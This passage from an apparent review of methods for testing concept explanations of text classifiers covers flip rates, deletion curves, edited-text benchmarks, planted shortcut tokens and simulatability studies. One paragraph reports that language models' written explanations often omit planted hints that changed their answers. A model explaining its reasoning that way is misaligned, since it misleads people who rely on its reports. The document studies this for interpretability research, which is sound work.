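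Flip rates vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On BERT, HI-Concept's flip rate was 53.0% for AG News. On offensive tweets, it was 1.7%, compared with 10.3% for ClassifSAE. On Llama 8B, removing a concept from IMDB reviews flipped 0.5% of predictions for HI-Concept and 22.3% for ClassifSAE. The best method on average may therefore not be the best for a particular classifier.

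The ordinary autoencoder's 16.0% flip rate on Llama 8B also calls for caution, because much of it comes from a 28.8% rate on tweet sentiment. The reconstruction reproduced only 70.5% of the classifier's decisions on that task. It had already changed the other predictions before any ablation, so the flips are poor evidence about the original classifier.

The ranking also depends on counting flips only among texts where the concept is active. On BERT, the average concept was active in 9.5% of texts for ClassifSAE, 39.2% for HI-Concept and 100% for ICA. Multiplying these shares by the conditional flip rates gives a rough overall flip rate of 1% for ClassifSAE, 12% for HI-Concept and 2.5% for ICA, which would put ClassifSAE below ICA. Ranking by overall rate would be unfair to concepts that are meant to be rare, but ClassifSAE's low rate means that removing one of its typical concepts changes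 few decisions across the dataset.

Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully reconcile influence with coherence. This describes HI-Concept and ClassifSAE reasonably well on BERT. On Llama 8B, however, ClassifSAE had the highest flip rate and was nearly as coherent as ConceptSHAP, the most coherent method. The results therefore seem to reflect the strengths and weaknesses of particular methods more than a trade-off that every method must face.

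Part of the gap in coherence comes from how often the concepts occur. For BERT on AG News, HI-Concept's concepts were each active in 33.5% of articles on average. Each class makes up a quarter of the data, so a concept that common must include articles from at least two classes. ClassifSAE limits each concept to about 10%, so a concept can fit inside one class, where its articles can more easily resemble one another.

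### When training rewards the test score

HI-Concept's high flip rates result partly from training with its causality loss, and Le Bail and colleagues say its first place was therefore to be expected. For this reason, the flip rates do not show that HI-Concept is better than a method trained for something else at finding the concepts a classifier uses.

Similarly, for image classifiers, FACE trains its concepts to preserve the classifier's predictions. LAD, the method introduced in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, uses text descriptions to fix where each named concept occurs in an image, then learns only the directions, without using the predictions. In the paper's test, which deletes the most important concepts, FACE had the best score on everyday photos, with 0.939 against LAD's 0.902, but LAD led on retinal images by 0.954 to 0.863. FACE's training therefore helped on everyday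 photos but did not guarantee the best score on retinal images.

A fairer comparison would use an intervention that none of the methods was trained on. For text classifiers, one option is to project each concept's direction out of the original activation, which treats every method's directions the same way. Methods that rebuild activations with a non-linear network might do worse on this test, because their directions were not designed to be subtracted. But a worse result would also show that their directions cannot explain much without the network.

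### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests a ranking of concepts. The analyst removes the most important concept, then the next one as well, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the score for the predicted class should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts with every concept score at zero and adds the concepts back, most important first. If the ranking is good, the score for the predicted class should rise quickly.

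The three negative excerpts in the example have an average "negative" score of about 1.7. Deleting "dull" first lowers the average to −3, and deleting "cast and crew" afterwards doesn't change it. If "cast and crew" is deleted first, the average stays the same and falls only when "dull" is deleted.

Jourdan and colleagues drew both curves for a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews, ordering the concepts by Sobol index, at random, and in the reverse of the Sobol order. The Sobol order did better than the random one on both curves and much better than the reverse. They repeated the test on ten sets of 10,000 reviews. IMDB contains only 50,000 reviews, so the sets must overlap, and the differences between them probably understate the uncertainty.

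The curves are good evidence that the top-ranked concepts affect the output more than the others. They are weaker evidence for COCKATIEL as a whole, because all three orders used the same concepts. If a single concept accounted for most of the effect on the output, any ranking that put it near the top would beat a random order. A comparison with gradients or random directions would have been a harder test.

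Curves can also reveal flaws in sets of concepts that score perfectly on a reconstruction test. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* replaced LAD's fixed concept locations with learned ones, which turned the method into ordinary NMF. On an ImageNet classifier, both versions reproduced all the decisions, but the change lowered the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507 and the insertion score only from 0.973 to 0.942. The insertion curve alone would therefore have shown little of the difference.

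### Ranking and testing with the same intervention

COCKATIEL ranks concepts by the effect of shrinking their scores, then tests the ranking by setting those scores to zero. One can fairly call this circular, since concepts chosen because removing them has a large effect are bound to have a large effect when removed.

Fel and colleagues prove a version of this for linear heads. They show that several rankings, including those based on gradient times score and on removing one concept at a time, get the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Each concept adds a fixed amount to the class score, so removing the concepts that add the most first lowers the score as fast as possible. The proof holds for any set of directions, including random ones with invented names.

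Only one layer follows the activations that COCKATIEL factorises, so the classifier's head is linear apart from the final conversion to probabilities. Much of what the curves confirm therefore follows from arithmetic. They could still have turned out badly, because Sobol indices ignore the sign of a contribution and the same order of concepts has to work for thousands of reviews.

The objection applies more to the ranking than to the measured effects. The 75% conditional flip rate for "dull" describes the head's behavior regardless of how the analyst chose that concept. The reasoning is circular only if the analyst presents the rate as independent evidence that the ranking method works.

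Analysts can make the test stricter by ranking the concepts on one set of texts and testing them on another. They can also rank by gradients and test by replacing scores with their averages. Neither change completely removes the guarantee for linear heads, so comparing the concepts with the same number of random directions is more informative. Editing the text is a more independent test because the change has to pass through the encoder.

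### Activations that no text produces

Ablation can create activations that the encoder never produces, and the head's response to them may not reflect its normal behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. It distinguishes harmless changes, which don't affect the following layers, from pernicious ones, which activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

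Both kinds can occur in the film-review example. Projecting "dull" out of e5 gave the activation (−0.4, 0.8, 2). If the encoder ends in a ReLU, it cannot produce the −0.4. The example's head only subtracts 3 from this number, so the impossible value causes no problem. But suppose the head had an extra unit that responded only to negative numbers and strongly favoured the label "negative". The unit would be inactive for every real review, but the ablation would activate it. The analyst might then wrongly conclude that removing a complaint makes a review more negative.

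Reconstructed activations can be unusual even before anyone removes a concept. Fel and colleagues measured how far they lay from the nearest real activations. On one image network, the distance was 2.44 for PCA, 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for k-means, but the methods differed much less on the two other networks. PCA can produce negative numbers where the network has none, which probably explains some of its larger distance.

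The simplest precaution is to try more than one replacement value. In the example, setting every "dull" score to the average, 4/3, flips e1, e2 and e5, the same excerpts as setting it to zero. If the two replacements disagreed, the result would depend on the choice of value and the analyst should not rely on it. The analyst can also use the concept's score from a different text, which at least guarantees a value that occurs in practice. Grant and colleagues adapt a training loss that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

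This objection is weakest when only a linear head follows the cut, which is also where the circularity objection is strongest. A linear head has no inactive parts for an unnatural activation to switch on, and removing a concept changes the class score by the same amount whatever else the activation contains. Cutting the classifier earlier makes the ranking less predetermined, but an unnatural activation can then affect the remaining layers in more ways. Similar results from a late and an earlier cut are better evidence than results from either cut alone.

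### Concepts that hide or borrow an effect

Removing one concept at a time can miss the influence of two concepts that carry the same information. Suppose a review is both slow and boring, and the explanation has a separate concept for each. Each concept adds 4 to the first number in the activation, and the head subtracts 3 from the total, giving a score of 5 for "negative". Removing either concept lowers the score to 1, so the prediction stays the same and each concept gets a flip rate of zero. Removing both lowers the score to −3 and flips the prediction.

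Le Bail and colleagues looked for this effect by removing groups of concepts. They assigned each concept to the class in which it was most active, then removed a growing share of each class's concepts, starting with the most active. In a language model trained on AG News, removing more ClassifSAE concepts steadily lowered accuracy. With the ordinary sparse autoencoder, accuracy fell less at first, but the total loss was about the same once all of a class's concepts were gone. The researchers attribute the smaller early loss to the fact that the ordinary autoencoder's concepts tended to be active together, so the remaining ones made up for those already removed.

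Their main benchmark may underestimate how much information survives an ablation. For ClassifSAE, they set every feature outside the chosen 20 to zero before removing any concept. Some of those features might have carried the same information as a removed concept, and the original classifier still has access to it. The flip rates therefore apply to a reduced activation, in which fewer features can replace a missing concept.

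One concept's effect can also be mistaken for another's. NMF run on the negative excerpts alone may return the mixed concept described earlier, "tedious scripts with famous casts". This concept is present only in e5, where removing it flips the prediction, so its conditional flip rate is 100%. A reader could conclude that a famous cast counts against a film, although the whole effect comes from the tedious script. Adding e3 and e4 to the pool solves the problem.

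A concept's measured effect can depend heavily on the other concepts in the set, as SVD shows. In the example, SVD finds two directions, and removing either one flips the prediction for all three negative excerpts. Both concepts therefore appear essential, although the head uses only one number.

Total Sobol indices help reveal hidden effects because they measure the effect of varying each concept while the others are partly masked. "Slow" and "boring" would each have an index of 0.5, even though their flip rates are zero. But the random masks create many combinations of scores that rarely occur in real texts, such as a high "slow" score and a "boring" score near zero. No index can separate ideas that the concept extraction has merged into one direction.

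An analyst can compute the correlations between concept scores, then remove strongly correlated concepts both separately and together. If removing them together has a much larger effect than removing them separately, the explanation should present them as a group. To test whether one concept's apparent effect actually comes from another, the analyst needs texts that contain one concept without the other. If the data have no such texts, someone has to write them.

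## Testing with edited texts and planted shortcuts

Editing a text and running it through the whole classifier tests a concept without directly altering any activations. It also tests whether the concept's name is accurate. For example, someone who knows only the name "complaints that the film is dull" can remove such complaints from a review. If the name is accurate, the concept score should fall, and if the classifier uses the concept, its output should change too.

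### Deleting or keeping the excerpts

The simplest edit is deletion. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for judging rationales, define two measures based on it. Let *p* be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the selected words:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone).

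A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because deleting the selected words removes the evidence. Its sufficiency should be close to zero or negative, because those words alone should keep the probability as high as before.

Take e5 from the film-review example, "a tedious script despite its famous cast". A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns its score *s* = 1 for "negative" into a probability of 0.73. The activations without "tedious" and without "cast" are the ones given earlier. Suppose also that "tedious" alone has the activation (3.5, 1.75, 0) and "cast" alone has (0, 1, 2):

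| Selected word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious" | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| "cast" | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. For a classifier of film reviews, scoring words at random gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, while LIME, a widely used attribution method, gave 0.187 and 0.093. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple model to the outputs, so a deletion test suits it.

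An analyst can apply the measures to a concept by deleting every passage that expresses it. This is worth doing twice, once with the passages that have the highest concept scores and once with passages chosen by a reader who knows the concept only by its label. If deleting the high-scoring passages changes the output much more than deleting the reader's passages, the label probably doesn't describe what raises the concept's score. Deleting the same number of random words provides a baseline for both.

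### Texts with missing words

Training a classifier on whole reviews does not determine how it should respond to a review with half its words missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that its response to such a review depends partly on its random starting weights and training settings. They imagine training a BERT classifier on single words, then testing it by replacing each word with the mask token. The training data never contained that token and so did not determine the classifier's prediction for it, but the measured importance of every word depends on that prediction.

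Hase and colleagues reject a common version of this objection, that we can't tell whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They say the cause is clear for a given classifier, because replacing the words changed the output. The problem is that people take an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, when it partly reflects accidents of training.

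The method used to remove words also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by measuring how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost when random words were removed. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the network's attention to the words or replaced them with the mask token. Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words often gave accuracy more than ten points below that of the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural a text is, because plausible replacements can add evidence for another class.

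Their main remedy is to add a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. On average, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points, and it raised accuracy on cut-up texts by as much as 22.9 points. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best selections from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for the ordinary classifier and 31.6 for the retrained one. Hase and colleagues attribute such gaps to the ordinary classifier's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. Retraining may also have taught the classifier to rely on more of the words, so the gap does not exactly measure the error caused by unfamiliar inputs.

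*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach, training the classifier on texts with masked tokens and adding a statistical test of whether the masked inputs still resemble the training data. Neither remedy suits an audit of an existing classifier.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. They fit a linear layer that makes predictions on inputs with missing parts agree better with predictions on the full inputs. Their examples include a brain-scan classifier whose predictions shifted towards "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the image, and a language model answering medical questions with some words replaced. The layer receives only the outputs, so it can correct a general shift towards one class but not an unusual shift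 on a particular text.

*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) supplements the ordinary measures with a gentler form of deletion, which sets random parts of each word's vector to zero instead of removing the word. For sufficiency, more important words keep more of their vectors. This avoids broken sentences, but partly zeroed vectors are also unusual inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the objection in its definition of faithfulness, under which an intervention is valid only if training prepared the model for the altered states. That would rule out deletion tests for most classifiers in use. For an audit, it seems more sensible to remove words in several ways and trust the results that hold across methods. Rewriting the text so that it still reads like an ordinary review addresses the problem more directly.

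### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduced the first large set of human-edited texts for testing concept explanations. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Each edit made the aspect positive, made it negative or removed it. The originals and edits together total 15,089 texts.

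The effect of an edit on a classifier *f* is the change in its class probabilities:

effect = *f*(edited text) − *f*(original text).

An explanation method has to predict this effect from the original text. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual effects, averaged over many pairs. If an edit to e5 lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.73 to 0.05, the effect is −0.68. A method that predicts −0.40 has an error of 0.28 for that class.

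People also rated every review from one to five stars, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the effects on people's ratings with those on a BERT classifier's:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT responded more strongly to service and ambiance than people did. A faithful explanation has to match BERT's column.

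Most of the explanation methods, including ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline predicts an edit's effect by finding another real review with the aspect ratings that the edited review should have. The predicted effect is the classifier's output for that review minus its output for the original. Only two methods matched the baseline on any measure of error. One was INLP, which repeatedly removes linearly encoded information about a concept from the activation.

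The comparison was harder for methods that received less information. The baseline had the direction of the change and estimates of every aspect's rating, while ConceptSHAP had neither. A method can hardly predict which way the rating will move if its input doesn't show whether the food got better or worse. The results are a good reason not to use ConceptSHAP's scores to predict the effect of a particular edit, but they are weaker evidence that its concepts are wrong.

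### Texts generated from a causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise CEBaB for having short texts and few concepts, and for relying on people's guesses about what a changed review would say. They instead have GPT-4o write texts from lists of concept values. Their three datasets, each with at least eight concepts, contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants.

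The researchers wrote a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. For job applicants, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the quality of the application. To change an applicant's gender, the researchers set the new value and recompute everything that depends on it, keeping the random inputs fixed. GPT-4o then writes the statement again from the same template and personal details, with no randomness in its choice of words.

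The new statement may therefore describe a different education as well as a different gender. This shows how the classifier would have treated the applicant if they had been a woman in this artificial world. But it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to mentions of gender, because the different education may have caused the whole change in the prediction. An analyst testing a single concept usually needs a CEBaB-style edit that keeps the other concepts, such as education, fixed.

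LIBERTy also adds a score for getting the order of effects right. If changing an applicant's education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.3 and changing the work experience raises it by 0.1, the explanation only has to give education the higher value. This is fairer to methods whose importance scores have an arbitrary scale. Guessing would get about half of the comparisons right. Averages over the classifiers and datasets were:

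| How the method predicts the effect | Error | Order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar real example, using an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Most similar real example, using predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Most similar real example, using a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edit written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, which erases a concept's linear traces from the activation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

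The LEACE figures cover only the medical posts and the models with open weights. Toker and colleagues tested only how ConceptSHAP ranks concepts for a whole dataset. In the two ConceptSHAP rankings they show, one of the top three concepts was among the three with the largest real effects.

Edits by language models had done better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits that serve as CEBaB's reference, whereas LIBERTy's reference comes from the process that generated the texts. Matching also has an advantage on LIBERTy, because it retrieves examples from that same process. The reversal is therefore not a good reason to give up on using language models to change one concept and keep the others fixed.

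### Chains of edits

CEBaB and LIBERTy both start from a fixed list of concepts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues instead have a language model find the concepts behind its own classifications. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, marks which classes each concept supports in each text, and then rewrites the texts to produce new combinations.

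Each original text starts a chain of 11 rounds. In each round, the model goes through the concepts and tries to rewrite the text so that each one supports a chosen class more or less strongly. The procedure accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changed as planned and no more than one or two others changed. After a failure, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. An algorithm then uses the accepted texts to draw a graph of which concepts influence one another and which influence the prediction.

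The researchers tested the graphs on three language models and three tasks. They predicted each model's classifications from the concepts with a direct arrow to the prediction, then did the same with other sets of concepts. Predictions from the graph's concepts were 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the average for the other sets. This is a modest improvement over a weak baseline, since some of the other sets had very few concepts. The comparison also tests only how well the concepts predict the classifications, while the arrows are meant to represent causes. Testing causation would require changing one concept at a time and checking whether the classification changes as the graph predicts.

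Applying edits in a chain, with each round editing the previous round's text, helps to cover many combinations of concepts. But small unintended changes can add up, and a text from the last round may differ from the original in many ways. To measure one concept's effect, an analyst should compare the texts from before and after a single edit.

### Using an edit to test a concept's label

Concepts extracted from activations don't come with labelled texts. As Poché and colleagues note, labelled concepts are hard to define, validate and match to a model's internal representations. An analyst can get around this by writing edits from the concept's label. The writer receives the label and some reviews, but no concept scores, and removes whatever the label describes. The analyst then runs both versions through the classifier and compares the concept score as well as the output:

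| Concept score | Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Changes | The label fits, and the classifier uses the concept |
| Falls | Stays the same | The label fits, but the classifier ignores the concept or has enough other evidence |
| Stays the same | Changes | The classifier responds to what the label describes, but this concept does not capture it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The label does not describe the concept |

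Adding the described content to reviews that lack it helps distinguish the two possibilities in the second row. If adding a complaint about pace has no effect even in a mild review with no other complaints, the classifier probably ignores such complaints.

When there are several concepts, the analyst can compare each one's effect with its stated importance. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations that language models write about their own answers. It correlates the effect of changing each concept with how often the explanation mentions that concept as a reason. On questions with a planted hint about the answer, the correlation for one model was only 0.27, partly because many hints changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. Importance scores from COCKATIEL or ClassifSAE could replace the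 frequency of mentions.

### Edits that change too much

It is hard to change only one thing in a natural-language text. Replacing "tedious" with "lively" in e5 gives "a lively script despite its famous cast", which now seems to imply that the cast is a drawback. The writer has to replace "despite" as well, and the classifier might respond to that word.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues illustrate their method with a patient whose headache gets worse in the light. The rewritten text no longer mentions light but adds that the headache began this morning. That new detail could affect a diagnosis, and a check of only the listed concepts would miss it if duration were not among them.

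CEBaB has the most thorough human check. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the intended aspect had changed as planned. But the labels cover only the four aspects, and many edits replaced much of the original wording, so the check could have missed changes in length or tone.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses two automatic checks on edits made by a language model. A short program confirms that the unwanted pattern is gone, and a different language model judges whether the meaning has stayed the same. This is safer than the approach of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, who acknowledge that the model under study judges its own edits. But when a text contains several suspicious patterns, *UNMASK* removes them together by default, so the effect of one pattern can be attributed to another.

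Someone still needs to read some of the edits. Luo and colleagues found that, in questions about two people, the language model often mixed up which answer referred to which person. They fixed this by calling the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" throughout.

Another useful control is a paraphrase by the same writer that leaves every concept unchanged. If paraphrasing shifts the classifier's probability by 0.05 on average, a shift of 0.06 after editing a concept is almost no evidence that the classifier uses that concept.

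### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a classifier to follow a rule they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) to test word scores for text classifiers. They were concerned with shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, which can lead a classifier to ignore the rest of the text.

They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each, they added altered copies of existing texts, making the dataset 20% larger. The copies contained special tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data, and a rule about these tokens determined the label. There were three kinds of rule:

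- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the class, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the class.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts containing the special tokens, every classifier trained with a rule was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly fell. The special tokens were therefore the correct answer to which words mattered most.

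The researchers counted how many of the rule's tokens each method placed at the top of its ranking. The table shows this share for the longer film reviews, for BERT and for an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network:

| Method | Network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
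| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient length worked very well for BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced the share of tokens found to around 0.4. All the results come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but these gaps are large. A method that passes on one network with one simple rule may fail on another network or a slightly harder rule.

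### Testing a concept method on a planted rule

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) applies a similar test to a concept method for audio classifiers. It counts a shortcut as learned only if the classifier does significantly better on test recordings that contain the planted sound than on matching ones without it. The method then scores 1 if one of its concepts matches the planted sound, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this procedure is specific to audio. But each classifier gives only a 0 or a 1, so comparing methods reliably requires training many classifiers.

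For a text classifier, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Invent two words, such as "zib" for negative and "zab" for not negative. Copy a random fifth of the training reviews, insert one of the words into each copy, and label the copy by that word, whatever the review says.
2. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on new reviews in which the invented word contradicts the opinion. The first classifier should nearly always follow the word, and the second should usually follow the opinion.
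4. Check that a simple classifier can tell from the activations which negative predictions involve "zib". If it can't, the chosen layer may no longer hold that information, and the analyst should try an earlier one.
5. Extract concepts as usual from a pool in which some of the texts contain the invented words.
6. Score the same excerpts with and without "zib", and find the concept whose score changes most consistently. Use half of the excerpts to choose this concept and the other half to test it.
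7. Record where the concept ranks in importance for texts with "zib", and ask someone who doesn't know the rule to label it.
8. Repeat the process with other random seeds, and extract concepts from the second classifier as a control.

The sixth step is not enough by itself, because the concept may mix the rule with something else. Suppose that "zib" adds 6 to the first number of an activation in the film-review example. Inserting "zib" into e3, "directed by a newcomer from Lyon", changes its activation from (0, 2, 4) to (6, 2, 4) and its prediction to "negative". Two NMF concepts can no longer rebuild all the activations exactly, so the method may merge "zib" with "dull", since both raise the first number. The merged concept would rank high and respond to "zib", but a reader might see only the complaints in its excerpts and miss the rule. Three concepts are enough to keep "zib", "dull" and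 "cast and crew" apart.

### From planted rules to natural ones

A planted token is easy to find because it always indicates the class, appears in about one training text in six, and has a single spelling. Failing to find it is a strong reason to doubt a method, but finding it is much weaker evidence that the method would find a shortcut that the classifier uses alongside legitimate evidence, when that shortcut occurs in 1% of texts and indicates the correct class only 70% of the time.

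Natural shortcuts can also involve an idea that is worded in many ways. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) links the concept "size" in a collection of shoe reviews to words such as "small", "sizing" and "9m". A method could group every excerpt containing "zib" by spelling alone and still fail to group excerpts that refer to size in these different words.

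*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants shortcuts of this broader kind in beer reviews. The classifier has to predict the palate rating, but each palate review comes with an aroma review that has the same rating, so the classifier can use opinions about aroma instead. Recovering this shortcut would be a harder test for a concept method, because the method would have to separate praise for aroma from praise for palate when the two always occur together in the training data.

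UNMASK offers a way to test methods on natural shortcuts. A language model proposes patterns as short programs, and statistical tests keep those associated with a particular label. Edits then show whether removing a pattern lowers the classifier's probability for that label. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, for example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction. Of ten patterns, the edits confirmed that BERT used nine and RoBERTa six, although both learned from the same data. Planting a rule would not have revealed this difference. On film-review sentiment, the edits confirmed none of the patterns.

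Researchers could score a concept method by how many of the confirmed patterns it finds. But they should not count its other concepts as errors, because UNMASK can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can write as a single line of code.

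## Testing whether the explanation helps someone predict the classifier

Simulatability measures how well an explanation helps someone predict a classifier's output on new texts. A person or a language model (the simulator) studies the explanation and then predicts the output for each text. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's actual output, even when that output is wrong.

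In their paper on Interpreto, Poché and colleagues describe two steps in simulating a classifier through its concepts. The simulator has to work out which concepts a text activates, then which class those concepts point to. A vague label makes the first step harder, and a wrong importance can cause errors in the second. The test therefore evaluates the concepts, labels and importances together, so a low score doesn't show which of them is at fault.

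Suppose someone learns that the film-review classifier predicts "negative" when an excerpt strongly complains that the film is dull, and that it ignores everything else. They then predict its output on four new excerpts:

| New excerpt | Correct label | Classifier's output | Guess without the explanation | Guess with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two hours felt like five" | negative | negative | negative | negative |
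| "a charming comedy" | not negative | not negative | not negative | not negative |
| "the acting is wooden" | negative | not negative | negative | not negative |
| "dull skies, glorious photography" | not negative | negative | not negative | not negative |

The explanation raises the score from 2 of 4 to 3 of 4. The whole gain comes from "the acting is wooden", which the classifier gets wrong. On the first two excerpts alone, both scores would be perfect, because the classifier is right and anyone who understands film reviews can predict its answers. The prediction for the last excerpt is still wrong because the explanation doesn't mention that the word "dull" can trigger the concept by itself.

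The simulator must not see explanations of the new texts, because they can reveal the answer. If the explanation of a new review lists "dull: +4" as a contribution to "negative", the simulator can name the class without learning anything about the classifier. A selector that encodes the class in its choice of words would also score very well this way.

### How ConSim works

*ConSim* uses language models as simulators, since a comparison of many methods would require too many human participants. Poché and colleagues divide each test into three phases:

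1. **Initial phase.** The simulator receives the list of classes and, in most versions, the important concepts for each class.
2. **Learning phase.** It receives 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each prediction. Some versions skip this phase.
3. **Evaluation phase.** It predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts without any explanation of them.

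The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gives the correct label should score about 50%.

The four datasets are film reviews from IMDB, film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, tweets labelled with four emotions, and short biographies labelled with ten occupations. In a sample prompt for the biographies, two concepts count towards "dentist". The top words for one include "dentistry", "tooth" and "teeth", and those for the other include "patel", "bangalore" and "delhi". The second concept could help a simulator predict a mistake, such as the classifier labelling a surgeon from Delhi as a dentist.

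The five classifiers are DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), T5, versions of both with a ReLU, which NMF needs, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that is prompted to classify. Poché and colleagues compared NMF, sparse autoencoders, ICA, PCA and SVD. They also tried using each number in the activation as a concept, and giving no explanation.

The simulator received the concepts in one of two formats. The first lists the five words that activate a concept most strongly and, if the concept's scores can be negative, the five that activate it least. In the second, the language model o1 proposes labels and writes example sentences for them, and each concept gets the label whose sentences activate it most. The word lists generally worked better. With o1's labels, the simulator ranked below the baseline without explanations on IMDB.

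The researchers ran 24,560 settings in all with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, which cost about $7. Because scores from different datasets are not comparable, the researchers compared methods in pairs within the same setting, giving two points for a win and one for a tie. A method's rank depends on how many of the others it beats or ties with overall.

### Which methods helped most

Matrix factorisation came first overall:

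| Concepts from | Win rate against no explanation | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | 65% | +7.6 points |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57% | +3.9 points |
| ICA | 57% | +3.5 points |
| Single numbers of the activation | 53% | +2.1 points |
| PCA | 47% | −1.8 points |
| SVD | 44% | −2.8 points |

NMF's lead in the table is less certain than it looks. NMF could run only on the two classifiers with a ReLU, so its average covers different settings from the other methods' averages. In direct comparisons, it beat the single numbers by only 1.0 point on average, and the single numbers ranked first on the DistilBERT version with a ReLU.

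Poché and colleagues point out that SVD, which came last, produces less useful concepts than NMF despite scoring higher on several standard measures. Choosing concepts by those measures can therefore give poor results. Across methods, simulatability had rank correlations of only 0.28 to 0.46 with four measures of how well the concepts preserve the activation or the output. Its strongest correlation, −0.62, was with the share of concepts active in a text, so explanations tended to help more when few concepts were active at once. This may explain why NMF and sparse autoencoders did well.

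Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. NMF ranked first with all three simulators, and SVD and no explanation ranked in the bottom two. The ranking therefore does not depend on one language model, but the three models may behave alike in ways that people don't. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown human simulators would produce the same ranking.

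### Whether the simulator uses the explanation

A language model can often guess a classifier's output from its own knowledge of the task. To prevent this, some *ConSim* settings replace class names with labels such as "Class_0". The effect of explanations from the three best methods depended heavily on this change:

| What the explanation adds to | Real class names | Anonymous class names |
|---|---|---|
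| Task description only | +1.7 points | +15.0 points |
| Task description and 20 example predictions | −0.3 points | +5.8 points |

With real class names, the researchers found no clear benefit. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was solving the task itself without using the concepts. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on the settings with anonymous class names.

Anonymous names create a different problem. If the explanation links "Class_0" to the words "surgery" and "surgeon", it reveals which occupation the label stands for. The simulator can then classify biographies by common sense, even with no information about how the classifier treats them.

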